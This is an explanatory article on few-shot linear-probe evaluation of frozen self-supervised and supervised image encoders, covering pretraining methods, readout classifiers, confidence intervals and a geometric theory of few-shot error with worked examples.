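# Few-shot linear-probe evaluation of self-supervised representations, and how they compare with supervised pretraining

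## What are self-supervised features and few-shot recognition?

Few-shot linear-probe evaluation measures how useful a pretrained neural network's internal description of images is. A researcher freezes the network's weights, feeds it a few labelled pictures from categories that were absent from its training, and fits a linear rule that predicts the labels from the numbers the network produces. The score is the share of new pictures that the rule classifies correctly. Much of the interest in this score comes from comparing supervised pretraining, which uses category labels supplied by people, with self-supervised pretraining, which uses the images alone.

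Labels are harder to obtain than images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists histopathology, remote sensing and astronomy among the fields that have many images but often lack descriptions of them. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the aim of self-supervised learning as training an encoder on unlabelled data so that its output transfers well to labelled tasks, especially when labels are scarce.

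### Encoders and features

An encoder is the part of a pretrained network that turns an input into a list of numbers. A standard example is ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small pattern detectors across the image) with about 23 million weights. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Successive layers turn these into coarser grids with more numbers at each position. The last grid has 7 by 7 positions, each with 2,048 numbers. Averaging over the 49 positions leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph.

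Those 2,048 numbers are the image's features, also called its representation. We can treat them as the coordinates of one point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A single coordinate does not have to correspond to anything a person could name. Recognition depends on where the points lie relative to one another, such as whether photographs of herons are close to other photographs of herons and far from photographs of storks.

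The other common design is the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The base-sized ViT in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) produces 768 numbers per image.

### Pretraining with labels

In supervised pretraining, the network receives an image together with its category, for instance one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. A final layer computes one score per category as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the correct category:

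$$L = -\log p_y, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'})}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score for category $c$, and $y$ is the correct category. The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct category a probability of 1, is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and grows without limit as it approaches 0. Training adjusts the encoder and the final layer together to lower the average loss.

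Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that this loss directly trains the last layer to make the categories linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide them. Late in training, the features of each category may even shrink towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. Supervised pretraining therefore trains the model on a task very close to the few-shot test, but with other categories. Self-supervised pretraining has no such obvious link to categories.

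### Pretraining without labels

A self-supervised network learns from a pretext task, a problem whose correct answers come from the data themselves. In early versions, the network learned to restore the colours of a grey photograph, reassemble shuffled image patches, or tell how far a picture had been rotated. The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) sorts modern methods into contrastive, non-contrastive and masked ones, and places self-distillation in the non-contrastive group. The DINO networks, which use self-distillation, deserve separate treatment because they are important in later comparisons.

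The standard example of **contrastive learning** is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It takes a batch of $B$ images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. For each view, SimCLR trains the network to identify the other member of its pair among the $2B-2$ views of other images, which are called negatives. The default batch of 4,096 images gives 8,190 negatives.

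The colour distortion is used because crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution. Without it, a network could match crops by colour alone and learn little about what they depict.

The loss for a positive pair $(i,j)$ is a version of InfoNCE:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Each $z$ is the network's output for one view. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two outputs pointing in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The numerator contains the similarity of the two partners. The denominator sums the corresponding terms for the partner and all the negatives, so the fraction behaves like a probability of choosing the partner. The loss falls when the partners move closer together and when the negatives move away.

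The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.8 and the only two negatives have similarities 0.2 and 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, the fraction is about 0.67 and the loss is 0.41, so pushing the negatives further away can still reduce the loss considerably. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is above 0.99 and the loss is almost zero, so only negatives nearly as similar as the partner would add much to it.

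*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the name InfoNCE. In that paper, the positive was a later stretch of the same signal, such as the next moments of a speech recording. The paper describes the loss as the cross-entropy of classifying the positive sample correctly. This is the supervised formula, except that the model identifies an input's partner instead of its category. Because the loss doesn't use categories, photographs of two different dogs are negatives for each other, just as a dog and a lorry are, and it is not obvious that such a loss should leave the dogs close together.

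**Non-contrastive learning.** Could one drop the negatives and only pull partners together? Done naively, this fails, because an encoder that produces the same output for every image satisfies the task perfectly. The name for this failure is collapse, and the methods in this family differ mainly in how they prevent it. (It is a different thing from neural collapse, in which the categories stay apart.)

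SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, passes both views through the same network to get outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$. A small additional network, the predictor, turns these into $p_1$ and $p_2$. The loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}(p_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}(p_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1))$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, the stop-gradient, tells the training procedure to treat its contents as a constant. Each update therefore moves the prediction towards the target and never the target towards the prediction. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the outputs collapsed. Their explanation, that the procedure alternates between two hidden optimisation problems, is a hypothesis with some supporting experiments.

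VICReg takes a more explicit route. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, add three penalties:

- The invariance term is the mean squared distance between the outputs for two views of one image.
- The variance term applies whenever the standard deviation of any output number, measured across the batch, drops below 1. A constant output is thus costly.
- The covariance term pushes the covariance between different output numbers towards zero, so that they do not all carry the same information.

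In their main setup, the first two terms have a weight of 25 and the third a weight of 1.

Terminology varies between papers. For example, *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* (Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi, 2025) calls SimSiam a contrastive method, although SimSiam uses no negative pairs.

DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, uses self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network with the same architecture. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, so it isn't trained separately. The method cuts two large crops and several small ones from each image. The student processes all of them and the teacher processes only the large ones, so the student has to learn to match the teacher's output for most of the scene when it sees only a small part.

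Both networks end in a softmax over many outputs, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. The outputs resemble category probabilities but have no predefined meaning. Two operations on the teacher's outputs together prevent collapse. Centering subtracts a running average, which stops one output from dominating but encourages a flat distribution. Sharpening uses a low softmax temperature, which has the opposite effect.

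DINOv2 and DINOv3 applied the approach to larger networks and image collections. The largest DINOv3 network has 7 billion parameters, and Siméoni and colleagues distilled it into a family of smaller ones. They designed DINOv3 to be used with frozen weights, so it suits probe tests.

**Masked prediction** trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. The masked autoencoder (MAE), described in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He et al., 2021), cuts each image into 196 patches and removes a random 75% of them. The encoder processes only the remaining 49, and a small decoder reconstructs the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The proportion hidden has to be high because neighbouring patches are so alike. If only a few were hidden, the network could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures, without recognising the objects.

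*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which predicts features, whereas MAE predicts pixels. One encoder processes a large visible block of the image. A predictor then estimates the features that a second encoder, a running average of the first, computes for four other blocks. The argument for this design is that exact pixel values include much detail that is irrelevant to what an image shows, and features can leave it out. I-JEPA also needs no hand-picked distortions, unlike SimCLR, whose designers had to decide in advance that colour shifts do not change what a picture is of. That decision adds a modest amount of human knowledge about categories, even though it is not a label.

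### The projection head

Many of these methods apply their loss to the output of an extra network rather than to the features themselves. SimCLR uses a small network called the projection head to turn the 2,048 features into the 128 numbers written as $z$ above. VICReg's head, the expander, instead increases the count to 8,192. After pretraining, researchers normally discard the head and keep the encoder. They also discard MAE's decoder and the final layer of a supervised network, which scores only the categories used in pretraining.

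The loss acts on the head's output, $z$, but the head is discarded after training. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the loss makes $z$ insensitive to every distortion used in training, and so removes information, such as colour or orientation, that a later task may need. The layer before the head can retain this information. In support, they trained small networks to detect which distortion an image had undergone, and these did better with the encoder's features than with the head's output. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, connects the head to partial collapse, in which many output numbers become redundant. The idea is to use the features from just before this happens.

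### Language supervision, a third kind

CLIP and SigLIP fall between supervised and self-supervised pretraining. They train an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned images so that each image's output matches its caption's. Siméoni and colleagues call this weak supervision. Annotators don't choose labels from a fixed list, but people do write the captions, which often name what is in the image. The scale also differs, with SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Later comparisons include such models, but their good scores are not evidence about learning from images alone.

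### The few-shot test

A category is known if it appears in pretraining and novel if it does not. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, so a category is novel only if its images were left out. Kataoka and colleagues ensured this with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories that belong to 20 broader groups. They randomly assigned ten groups to pretraining and kept the other ten, with their 50 categories, for the test. This separation is harder to maintain with very large pretraining collections. DINOv3's training data include some ImageNet images, so ImageNet's categories are not novel for it, although it was trained without their labels.

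Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) set out the usual form of the test in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. In an $m$-shot, $N$-way test, the classifier receives a support set of $m$ labelled images from each of $N$ novel categories. It must then assign new test images to those categories. A 1-shot, 5-way test supplies five labelled images, and random guessing gets 20% right. The pairwise test of Kataoka and colleagues is 10-shot and 2-way, so it supplies twenty labelled images and random guessing gets 50% right.

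The encoder stays frozen, meaning its weights remain as pretraining left them, and only the linear probe on top is fitted to the new examples. Fine-tuning, the alternative, adjusts the encoder's weights as well. Alain and Bengio, who introduced these probes to inspect networks layer by layer, write one as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the list of features, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per category, and $b$ holds one constant per category. The probe predicts the category with the largest output. Assigning each image to the category whose average features are nearest is a special case of this probe.

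Many of the papers above use "linear evaluation" for a different test, in which the probe trains on the full labelled ImageNet set, often after the encoder has pretrained on the same images without labels. Like few-shot evaluation, this test uses a frozen encoder and a linear probe, but it has many labels and no novel categories.

One reason to test with so few examples is that it takes little computation, since the encoder processes each image only once and the linear rule is fitted to the stored features. Another is that the test resembles a human ability. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a child who learns what a giraffe is from one picture in a book, and Kataoka and colleagues have in mind infants who tell categories apart before they have words for them. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* models the learning of a new concept as a linear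 readout from an existing representation, with coatis and numbats as the unfamiliar animals.

The main reason for using a linear probe, though, is that it isolates what pretraining supplied. A 5-way probe on 2,048 features has 10,245 trainable parameters, against 23 million in the encoder, and it can only draw flat boundaries between fixed features. If it succeeds on new images, the encoder must have already made the categories separable by such boundaries. Failure is harder to interpret, because information can be present in a form that no linear rule can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

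## How is the few-shot score computed?

A few-shot test is a small classification problem that a program assembles at random from a pool of labelled images. One common pool is miniImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues built from 100 ImageNet categories with 600 images each. Researchers usually reserve 64 of these categories for pretraining and 16 for choosing settings, which leaves 20 novel categories for the test. A typical 5-way, 5-shot evaluation then runs as follows:

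1. Pick 5 of the 20 novel categories at random.
2. From each category, draw 5 support images and 15 different test images.
3. Pass all 100 images through the frozen encoder and store their features at one chosen layer.
4. Fit a classifier to the 25 labelled support images.
5. Classify the 75 test images and record the share that it gets right.
6. Repeat with new categories and images, then average the results.

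Papers call each round a task or an episode, and the test images queries. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, write the accuracy of round $t$ and the final score essentially as

$$A_t = \frac{\text{correct predictions in round } t}{NQ}, \qquad \bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t$$

where $N$ is the number of categories, $Q$ the number of test images per category and $T$ the number of rounds. A common value of $T$ is 600, but some papers use thousands.

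In step 3, most papers use the last layer before the part of the network they discard. Kataoka and colleagues instead repeat the whole test at each layer of the encoder, because the results can differ between layers.

The same procedure works for sound. In *On the Transferability of Large-Scale Self-Supervision to Few-Shot Audio Classification*, Heggan, Budgett and colleagues (2024) froze 13 self-supervised audio networks and fitted a new linear classifier in each of 10,000 rounds. These networks produce a list of features for every moment of a recording, so the researchers had to combine the lists into one. Averaging them over time, much as ResNet-50 averages over the positions in an image, worked best on their validation data.

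### The nearest-centroid rule

The simplest classifier for step 4 averages the support features of each category and assigns a test image to the category with the nearest average. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) calls these averages prototypes. Each prototype is an estimate of its category's centroid from $m$ images.

With two categories, this rule amounts to drawing a flat boundary. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two centroids and $x$ the features of a test image. The image goes to the first category if its squared distance to $b$ exceeds its squared distance to $a$. When we expand the squares, the term $\|x\|^2$ cancels:

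$$\|x-b\|^2 - \|x-a\|^2 = 2(a-b)\cdot x - \left(\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\right)$$

The dot means that we multiply matching coordinates and add up the products. Since $\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2 = (a-b)\cdot(a+b)$, the right-hand side equals $2(w \cdot x - \beta)$, with

$$w = a - b, \qquad \beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot(a+b)$$

So the rule takes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a threshold. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. This hyperplane crosses the segment between the two centroids at the midpoint and at a right angle.

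Suppose an encoder produces only two features, and the test is 3-shot. The support images of the first category have features (2,1), (3,2) and (4,0), and those of the second have (0,3), (1,5) and (−1,4). The centroids are $a = (3,1)$ and $b = (0,4)$, so $w = a - b = (3,-3)$. The midpoint is (1.5, 2.5), which gives a threshold of $4.5 - 7.5 = -3$.

A test image at (2,2) has a weighted sum of $6 - 6 = 0$. This is 3 above the threshold, so the image goes to the first category. Its squared distance is 2 to the first centroid and 8 to the second, which gives the same classification. The difference of 6 is twice the margin of 3, consistent with the formula. Another image from the first category, at (1,3), has a weighted sum of −6. This is 3 below the threshold, so the rule wrongly assigns it to the second category. If these were the only two test images, the accuracy for the round would be 50%.

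Snell and colleagues show that the rule stays linear for any number of categories. For a category with centroid $c_k$, the negative squared distance is

$$-\|x-c_k\|^2 = -\|x\|^2 + 2c_k\cdot x - \|c_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every category, so it cannot affect which one is chosen. The remaining terms form a linear probe with weights $2c_k$ and constant $-\|c_k\|^2$. These weights are computed directly from the averages, without the optimization used to fit an ordinary linear probe.

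In their pairwise test, Kataoka and colleagues run the two-category version on all 1,225 pairs of novel categories. They average each pair's error rate over different random choices of images and record it in a table called the error-pattern matrix, which shows which categories the features confuse.

### Why separating the support set proves nothing

With so few support images, we learn nothing about the features from the fact that a linear probe sorts those images correctly. For example, there might be ten support images, five from each of two categories, and an encoder with 2,048 features. A probe for two categories then has 2,049 adjustable numbers, one weight per feature and a constant. Requiring an output of exactly +1 for the first five images and −1 for the others gives ten equations in 2,049 unknowns. These equations have a solution unless the images' feature vectors line up in some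 exact way, such as three of them lying on one straight line.

This argument does not depend on the labels. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to give ten images one of two labels, and a flat boundary almost always exists for each, including labellings that mix herons and lorries at random. Such a boundary would usually exist even if the encoder had random weights. Low-dimensional spaces are much more restrictive. In two dimensions, for example, no line can separate one diagonally opposite pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

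Because there are far more unknowns than equations, infinitely many boundaries fit the ten support images, and they can classify a new image differently. A boundary fitted to random labels would get about half of the new images right. Only the test images can therefore show whether the features place other members of a category on the correct side.

In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) measured how much the decision boundary can vary when only a few labelled images determine it. Their main encoder produced 2,560 features, while a 5-way, 1-shot test supplied only five labelled points. They took 400 candidate support images per category and, changing one image at a time, searched for the combinations that gave the worst and best accuracy.

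On small photographs from CIFAR-100, one linear classifier averaged 71% accuracy with random support images, 5% with the worst and 88% with the best. The photographs were unaltered, and many looked like ordinary examples of their categories. The five support images could be chosen in $400^5$, or about ten trillion, ways, so a deliberate search finds much worse sets than a random draw normally would. Even with ten images per category, the worst result was 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

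### Other readouts

A readout is the classifier that researchers fit to the frozen features. Readouts differ mainly in how they choose among the many boundaries that fit the support set.

**Logistic regression** chooses the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss on the support set plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

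Here $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct category of support image $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some penalty is necessary because the support set is almost always separable. Without a penalty, scaling up the weights of a probe that separates the set would make every correct prediction more confident and lower the loss, so the weights would grow without limit.

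A **support vector machine** finds the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the closest support images on either side. Images far from the boundary don't affect it, whereas every support image affects a centroid.

**$k$-nearest neighbours** has no weights to fit. It gives the test image the most common label among the $k$ closest support images. Its decision boundary can bend, so it is not a linear probe and can separate classes that no flat boundary could. In a 1-shot test with $k=1$, it is identical to the nearest-centroid rule under the same distance, because each centroid is a single image.

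Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, compared several of these readouts on the same supervised encoders. On miniImageNet with five support images per category, logistic regression reached 78.3% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier 70.0%. With one support image per category, the scores were closer, at 58.7% and 56.3%. In a separate comparison on ten image collections, logistic regression averaged 68.0% and a support vector machine 65.4%, although the support vector machine did better on handwritten characters and traffic signs.

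The 1-shot gap is odd, since with one image per category there is little for logistic regression to learn that a nearest-neighbour rule would miss. Tian and colleagues attribute it to the scale of the features. When they scaled each image's feature vector to length 1, the two readouts performed about equally in the 1-shot test, though logistic regression kept its lead with five images. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019, a different group from the one behind SimCLR), reports results that fit this explanation. Their nearest-neighbour rule used cosine distance, which ignores vector length. It scored 44.2% with one image per category, against 42.1% for a trained linear classifier, and 56.7% against 62.5% with five.

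The length of a feature vector also affects the centroid rule. Two images with feature vectors (3,1) and (6,2) have features in the same proportions but lie about 3.2 apart. Dividing each vector by its length makes them coincide. Hou and Sato (2021), in *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification*, observe that supervised training with a linear final layer tends to stretch each category's features along the line from the origin through its centroid. In their experiments, the centroid rule did worse than a trained linear classifier on the raw features but matched it on features scaled to unit length.

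*Diversity with Cooperation* (2019) reports 77.3% accuracy for the centroid rule and 77.0% for a more complex learned classifier across 1,000 five-shot rounds, a difference well within the error margins. The centroid rule can still be less accurate than the best linear classifier when a category's features spread much more in some directions than in others.

The centroid rule is also easier to use, because it has no penalty strength to set and a new category requires only one more average, whereas logistic regression must be refitted. But the scores above differ by up to eight percentage points between readouts with the same encoder, so a few-shot score is hard to interpret without knowing the readout. Whether the readout also changes the ranking of encoders is a separate question.

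### How a plain classifier became the standard test

The centroid rule became popular through prototypical networks, which Snell and colleagues trained specifically for it. They built thousands of simulated few-shot tests from known categories and adjusted the encoder in each one to move images closer to the correct centroid. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. With a four-layer encoder, prototypical networks scored 49.4% on 1-shot and 68.2% on 5-shot miniImageNet tests, compared with 43.6% and 55.3% for the earlier matching networks.

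Researchers then proposed many meta-learning methods that were more elaborate. Chen and colleagues compared four meta-learning methods, including matching networks and prototypical networks, with a much simpler baseline that trains an ordinary classifier on the known categories, freezes the encoder, and fits a new linear layer to the support images. They found that earlier researchers had underestimated this baseline because they trained it without random crops, flips and colour changes. Adding these raised its 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5%.

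With an 18-layer encoder, the baseline reached 74.3%, against 73.7% for prototypical networks and 66% to 70% for the other three methods. It also did best when the encoder was trained on miniImageNet and tested on bird species, scoring 65.6% against 62.0% for the best meta-learning method. But in 1-shot tests on birds, after training on other bird species, the baseline scored 65.5% and matching networks scored 73.5%.

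Tian and colleagues obtained a stronger result with logistic regression on a frozen 12-layer encoder. On miniImageNet it scored 62.0% with one image and 79.6% with five, close to the 62.6% and 78.6% of MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark whose known and novel categories differ more in meaning, it beat MetaOptNet by about three percentage points or more. Fine-tuning the encoder for each test did not appear to help. An earlier paper fine-tuned a wide 28-layer network on the support images and reported 57.7% on 1-shot miniImageNet, while Tian and colleagues got 61.1% with the same architecture frozen.

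They then replaced the supervised encoder with self-supervised ones. They pretrained 50-layer networks on the images of the known categories, without their labels, using the contrastive methods MoCo and CMC:

| Pretraining | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 57.6% | 73.8% |
| MoCo | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| CMC | 56.1% | 73.9% |

The CMC network had a slightly different design, with two encoders of half the usual width. Even so, these results made the frozen-encoder test a natural way to compare pretraining methods. If a plain classifier can match methods that train specifically for few-shot learning, most of the ability must come from the features. The same test can also be applied to encoders trained without labels and to those trained with a million labels.

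### What the confidence interval covers

Accuracy varies a lot between rounds, since some rounds happen to contain similar categories or unhelpful support images. Papers therefore report the average with a 95% confidence interval,

$$\bar{A} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across rounds. If $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points, 600 rounds give an interval of ±0.8 and 10,000 rounds one of ±0.2.

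The interval shows how precisely the average is known, but the score from a single set of labelled images can fall far outside it. In *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) ran 500 5-way, 1-shot rounds with a method based on logistic regression. The average was 69.0%, with an interval from 68.1% to 69.9%, but the worst round scored 37% and the best nearly 100%. More rounds would have narrowed the interval without making any single round more reliable, and a user with only five labelled photographs gets just one round.

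The formula also assumes that rounds are independent, but rounds drawn from a small pool reuse the same images, which affects comparisons between encoders. Lafargue and colleagues give the example of DTD, a collection of textures with 840 images in its test split. A 5-way, 5-shot round with 15 test images per category uses 100 images, so 600 rounds use each image about 71 times on average. The usual interval then measures the variation from sampling within those 840 images, but not how much the result would change with another 840 pictures of textures.

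To include that uncertainty, they drew rounds without ever reusing an image. This leaves room for only about eight rounds on DTD, and the intervals become much wider:

| Encoder, with logistic regression | Images reused | No image reused |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.6% ± 0.5 | 84.0% ± 4.5 |
| DINO | 83.3% ± 0.5 | 86.1% ± 4.7 |

DINO appears to win clearly under the usual intervals, but the wider intervals overlap. This matters less for large datasets. On Quickdraw, which has 7.7 million test images, the intervals without reuse were narrower than the usual ones because so many separate rounds were possible.

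Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing both encoders on the same rounds and computing the interval for the difference in accuracy. This pairing helps because a round that is hard for one encoder is often hard for the other. In one comparison on traffic signs, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If each accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, that correlation reduces the standard deviation of their difference from about 14 points to about 8. Across 135 comparisons without image reuse, pairing raised the number of conclusive results from 57 to 94.

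### Why the number of categories matters

Random guessing gets 50% right in a 2-way test, 20% in a 5-way test and 0.1% in a 1,000-way test, so the same score can reflect features of very different quality. An accuracy of 50% is impressive in a 1,000-way test but no better than guessing in a 2-way test.

A larger test is also harder because the correct category has to beat more rivals. Suppose the correct centroid is closer than any given rival 95% of the time, and these contests are independent. The accuracy would be 95% with two categories, 81% with five, and practically zero with 1,000. Real scores fall more slowly, since an image that is easy to tell from one rival is often easy to tell from others. Chen and colleagues measured the fall by testing their 18-layer baseline on 5-shot miniImageNet with different numbers of categories:

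| Categories | Chance level | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by chance | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 74.3% | 3.7 | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 55.0% | 5.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 42.0% | 8.4 | 39% |

Every row uses the same encoder. The 20-way result looks best if each score is divided by the chance level, but the 5-way result looks best if we measure how much of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy the classifier closes. Neither correction puts the scores on a common scale, so to compare two encoders fairly, we have to test both with the same number of categories, drawn from the same pool.

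## Which properties of the features determine the score?

When two encoders get different few-shot scores with the same readout and the same categories, the difference must come from how each encoder arranges the images in feature space. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) derived a formula for the nearest-centroid rule. It predicts the error on a pair of categories from how far apart they are, how large each one is, how many directions each spreads in, and how much each spreads towards the other. The formula does not include the pretraining method, so it applies equally to supervised and self-supervised encoders.

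### A category as an ellipsoid

If we pass many photographs of coatis through an encoder, we get a cloud of points. The theory treats this cloud as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with perpendicular axes of different lengths, though its actual shape may be more complicated. The ellipsoid's centre is the category's centroid, and its axes come from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

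Let $R_i^2$ be the variance of the points along axis $i$. Two numbers then summarise the cloud:

$$R^2 = \sum_i R_i^2, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i R_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i R_i^4}$$

The first is the average squared distance of a point from the centroid, which measures the size of the category. The second, the participation ratio $D$, measures its dimension. If the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions, $D = k$. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $D = 36/18 = 2$ rather than 3, because the first direction has most of the variance. $D$ is usually much smaller than the number of features. For categories in ResNet-50's 2,048 features, Sorscher and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 35.

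*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* explains why an ellipsoid, though a crude description of a cloud, is enough here. The centroid rule places its boundary using only the averages of the support images, so the finer details of a cloud's shape have little influence on the boundary.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Take two categories with true centroids $a$ and $b$, a distance $d$ apart. The rule only has estimates of these, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, each the average of $m$ support images. For a test image $x$ from the first category, consider

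$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat b\|^2 - \|x-\hat a\|^2\right)$$

The rule classifies $x$ correctly when $h$ is positive. The value of $h$ depends on which test image and which support images we happen to draw. Because it adds up many small contributions, it roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the error rate is the share of that curve below zero. This share depends only on the average of $h$ divided by its standard deviation, which is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. If we measure everything relative to the size of the first category, the main terms are

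$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S + \left(R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m} + \dfrac{O_b}{m} + O_a}}$$

with

$$S = \frac{d^2}{R_a^2}, \qquad O_a = \frac{d^2 v_a}{R_a^4}, \qquad O_b = \frac{d^2 v_b}{R_a^4}$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the variances of the two categories along the line that joins their centroids. The predicted error on images from the first category is $H(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$, where $H(z)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the right of $z$. This is 50% at $z = 0$, 16% at 1, 2.3% at 2 and 0.1% at 3.

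The formula contains four kinds of term:

- The signal, $S$, is the squared distance between the centroids relative to the size of the category. A larger signal lowers the error.
- The bias, $R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1$, compares the two sizes. It is zero when they are equal and negative when the tested category is the larger one, which raises the error.
- The dimension, $D_a$, determines how much the error in the estimated centroid $\hat a$ disturbs the comparison of distances. A higher dimension lowers the error.
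- The signal-noise overlaps, $O_a$ and $O_b$, measure how much the categories vary along the line between their centroids. Larger overlaps raise the error.

The bias, the dimension term and $O_b$ all come from having imperfect estimates of the centroids, so they shrink as $1/m$ when the support set grows. $O_a$ does not shrink, because it comes from the test image, and there is only ever one of those at a time. With exact centroids the formula reduces to

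$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{S}{2\sqrt{O_a}} = \frac{d/2}{\sqrt{v_a}}$$

which is the distance from the centroid to the midpoint, counted in standard deviations of the category along that line. The ratio $v_a/d^2$ is the directional CDNV, which Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, use to explain why features learned without labels work well.

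### A worked example

Suppose the signal is 0.5, the categories have equal radii, their dimension is 35 and both overlaps are 0.005. With one support image per category,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{1/35 + 0.005 + 0.005}} \approx 1.27$$

and $H(1.27)$ is about 10%. The table repeats the calculation for more support images and for a dimension of 12, which is roughly what Sorscher and colleagues estimated for categories in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

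| Support images per category | Error with dimension 35 | Error with dimension 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Exact centroids | 0.02% | 0.02% |

These errors are low because most of the variation within each category is at right angles to the line between the two centroids. If we set $R^2 = 1$, a typical image is 1 away from its own centroid and the centroids are only 0.71 apart, so the categories seem to overlap heavily. But the standard deviation along the line between the centroids is only 0.1, which puts the midpoint 3.5 standard deviations from either one.

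The short formula is less reliable with a single support image. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a course project by Kishida, lists the smaller terms that the formula omits, two of which shrink as $1/m^2$. In this example, they could raise the one-shot error from 10% to as much as 17%, but the five-shot error only from 1.0% to 1.4%.

According to Kishida, most of the error comes from badly estimated centroids when $m$ is small, and from the overlap $O_a$ when $m$ is larger. In the example, the change happens at about seven support images per category. Beyond that, more images help less and less as the error approaches a floor that only a different encoder or readout could lower.

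### Why high dimension helps

A category is easier to learn when its images vary in more ways, because the rule compares a test image with support images that are themselves off-centre.

In the one-shot case of the example, again with $R^2 = 1$, the test image and its category's support image each lie about 1 from their category's centroid. If they deviate in unrelated directions, the squared distance between them is about $1 + 1 = 2$. The squared distance from the test image to the other category's support image is about 2.5, because it also includes the squared distance of 0.5 between the centroids. The rule works as long as random fluctuations in the squared distances rarely exceed this difference of 0.5.

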